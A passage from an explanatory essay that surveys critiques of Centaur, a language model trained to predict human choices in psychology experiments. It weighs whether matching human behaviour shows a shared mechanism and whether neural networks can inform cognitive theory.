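A model can predict people's choices well one at a time and still behave nothing like them. Suppose a game has two slot machines, and the better one becomes the worse one halfway through 100 rounds. A player chooses the left machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses the right one for the other 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it never switches machines.

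Namazova and colleagues, whose paper uses a similar example, tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks. In a game like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama did, though the choices were made by a standard learning model, not by people. When it played alone, it adapted to the change less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The third task, which Centaur had not trained on, was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the task. When it played alone, it made many more errors than people do, including errors from sticking to the old rule.

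The two teams disagree about the remaining task, the horizon task. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. But people explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they find, and Namazova and colleagues did not see this effect in Centaur's play. Both findings could be right, because two players can earn similar amounts while choosing differently from round to round. In that case, matching people's total reward was too easy a test of whether Centaur chooses as they do.

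### Whether a predictor can lead to a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise Psych-101 and the effort behind it, but they think Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to model the whole mind as a set of stated mechanisms, such as kinds of memory. Both theories rule out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur would presumably fit made-up data showing that result if it were trained on them.

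This is much the same complaint as Chomsky's about language models, and Piantadosi's reply that a trained network carries out one specific computation applies here too. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial players suggests that training on human data did make it more specific. But nobody can state what it now rules out. Researchers have to run Centaur to find out whether it forbids a result, while they can find this out about ACT-R by reading it.

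Orr and colleagues also call Centaur's generality partly an illusion, because the model only predicts the next piece of text. The variety comes from the people who turned 160 experiments into text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) formally describes Centaur as receiving the instructions and all the earlier outcomes at every step and returning the next outcome. The criticism seems a little unfair, since one could also describe a person in the experiments as only ever pressing the next button. A stronger objection is that many of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur read a description. Orr and colleagues note that Centaur's developers have not tested whether people behave the same way when given the text versions.

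### Separating performance from mechanism

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the central mistake the "ascription fallacy". Someone who commits it sees an artificial system perform as people do, and then explains its performance with the theory that explains human performance. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues compare this to saying that an aeroplane flies the way a bird does.

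They also tried to show that Centaur's results are not special. They gave five recent language models a description of the two-step task (the game with the spaceships and carpets) but no training on Psych-101. Some of the models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur had, and models without special training also matched brain scans closely. If very different systems all match people, Pr(P | not Q) in Bayes's theorem is high, so a match is weak evidence about mechanism.

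The behavioural part of this evidence has weaknesses. It rests on only 300 human decisions, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The companies that run the models don't always reveal the probabilities behind an answer, so Da Pelo and colleagues requested each answer 150 times and counted the results. But they used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, so the counts are poor estimates of the probabilities.

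Instead of judging systems by their performance, they propose scoring how plausible each one is as a model of the mind. Half of the score depends on how many mechanisms from an accepted cognitive theory the system has, a quarter on how many kinds of task it covers, and a quarter on how well it matches people's accuracy, errors and response times. A perfect mimic with none of the right mechanisms would therefore get about 0.5 out of 1. The score counts performance and mechanism separately, but it assumes that psychologists already know which mechanisms people have. Guest and Martin object to calling any model "plausible" for this reason, since the field is still trying to find the brain's mechanisms.

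### What Centaur's developers say

Marcel Binz, who led the project, has accepted part of the criticism. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether Centaur points to a new theory of the mind, he said it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories and show how much human behaviour a single model can capture. His team was also making Psych-101 five times larger. Live Science asked the developers about Liu and Ding's experiments but received no answer before publication.

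Using Centaur as a benchmark is sensible. If it predicts choices that a theory does not, the theory is probably missing something, whether or not Centaur works like a mind. But the tests with past choices alone complicate this, because some of what a theory of reward learning misses may be people's habit of repeating earlier choices. A psychologist who kept adding parts to the theory until it predicted choices as well as Centaur might end up modelling that habit.

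The *Nature* paper is also more careful than some of its critics suggest. It calls a computational model that can predict behaviour in any domain a step towards a unified theory, and leaves translating Centaur into such a theory to future research. It proposes looking inside Centaur for hypotheses about how people represent knowledge, then testing them in new experiments with people. Guest and Martin recommend the same order, in which researchers propose a mechanism first and then test it against data.

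### Networks as a source of hypotheses

In their 2024 review article *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?*, McGrath and colleagues defend this approach in general. They argue that interpretability research has begun to describe the insides of networks in psychological terms, by identifying parts with recognisable functions. They conclude that networks can inform theories of cognition and how it develops.

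Such findings can bear on psychology even if the human mind works differently from the network. Suppose a theorist claims that nobody could learn a certain grammatical relation from examples alone. A network that had learned it that way, and that researchers had shown to use it, would refute the claim, because the claim is about what is possible. Researchers would need further evidence to show that children learn the relation the same way, particularly as language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. They could check whether the network and children make the same mistakes at the same stages, or whether a change that disrupts one also disrupts the other.

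Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues expect much less from trained networks. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they return to an older idea of artificial intelligence as a source of concepts, formal models and proofs that help people build theories. They call systems that merely imitate people decoys, and they support this with a theorem. In the theorem, engineers can sample as many situations as they like, together with what people do in them, and want a program that behaves like people noticeably more often than chance. They prove, under standard assumptions, that no feasible method can find such a program for every possible pattern of behaviour.

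Like the theorems about circuits, this one is about the worst case. Human behaviour may be far more orderly than the hardest patterns, and Centaur already predicts much of it better than chance. The advice about theories doesn't depend on the theorem, though. The formula with σ in the study of the four experts is a theoretical tool of the kind Van Rooij and colleagues want. It implies that people with σ below 0.8 should choose product B in the example above and people with σ above 0.8 should choose A. A psychologist can then look for both groups in a new experiment.
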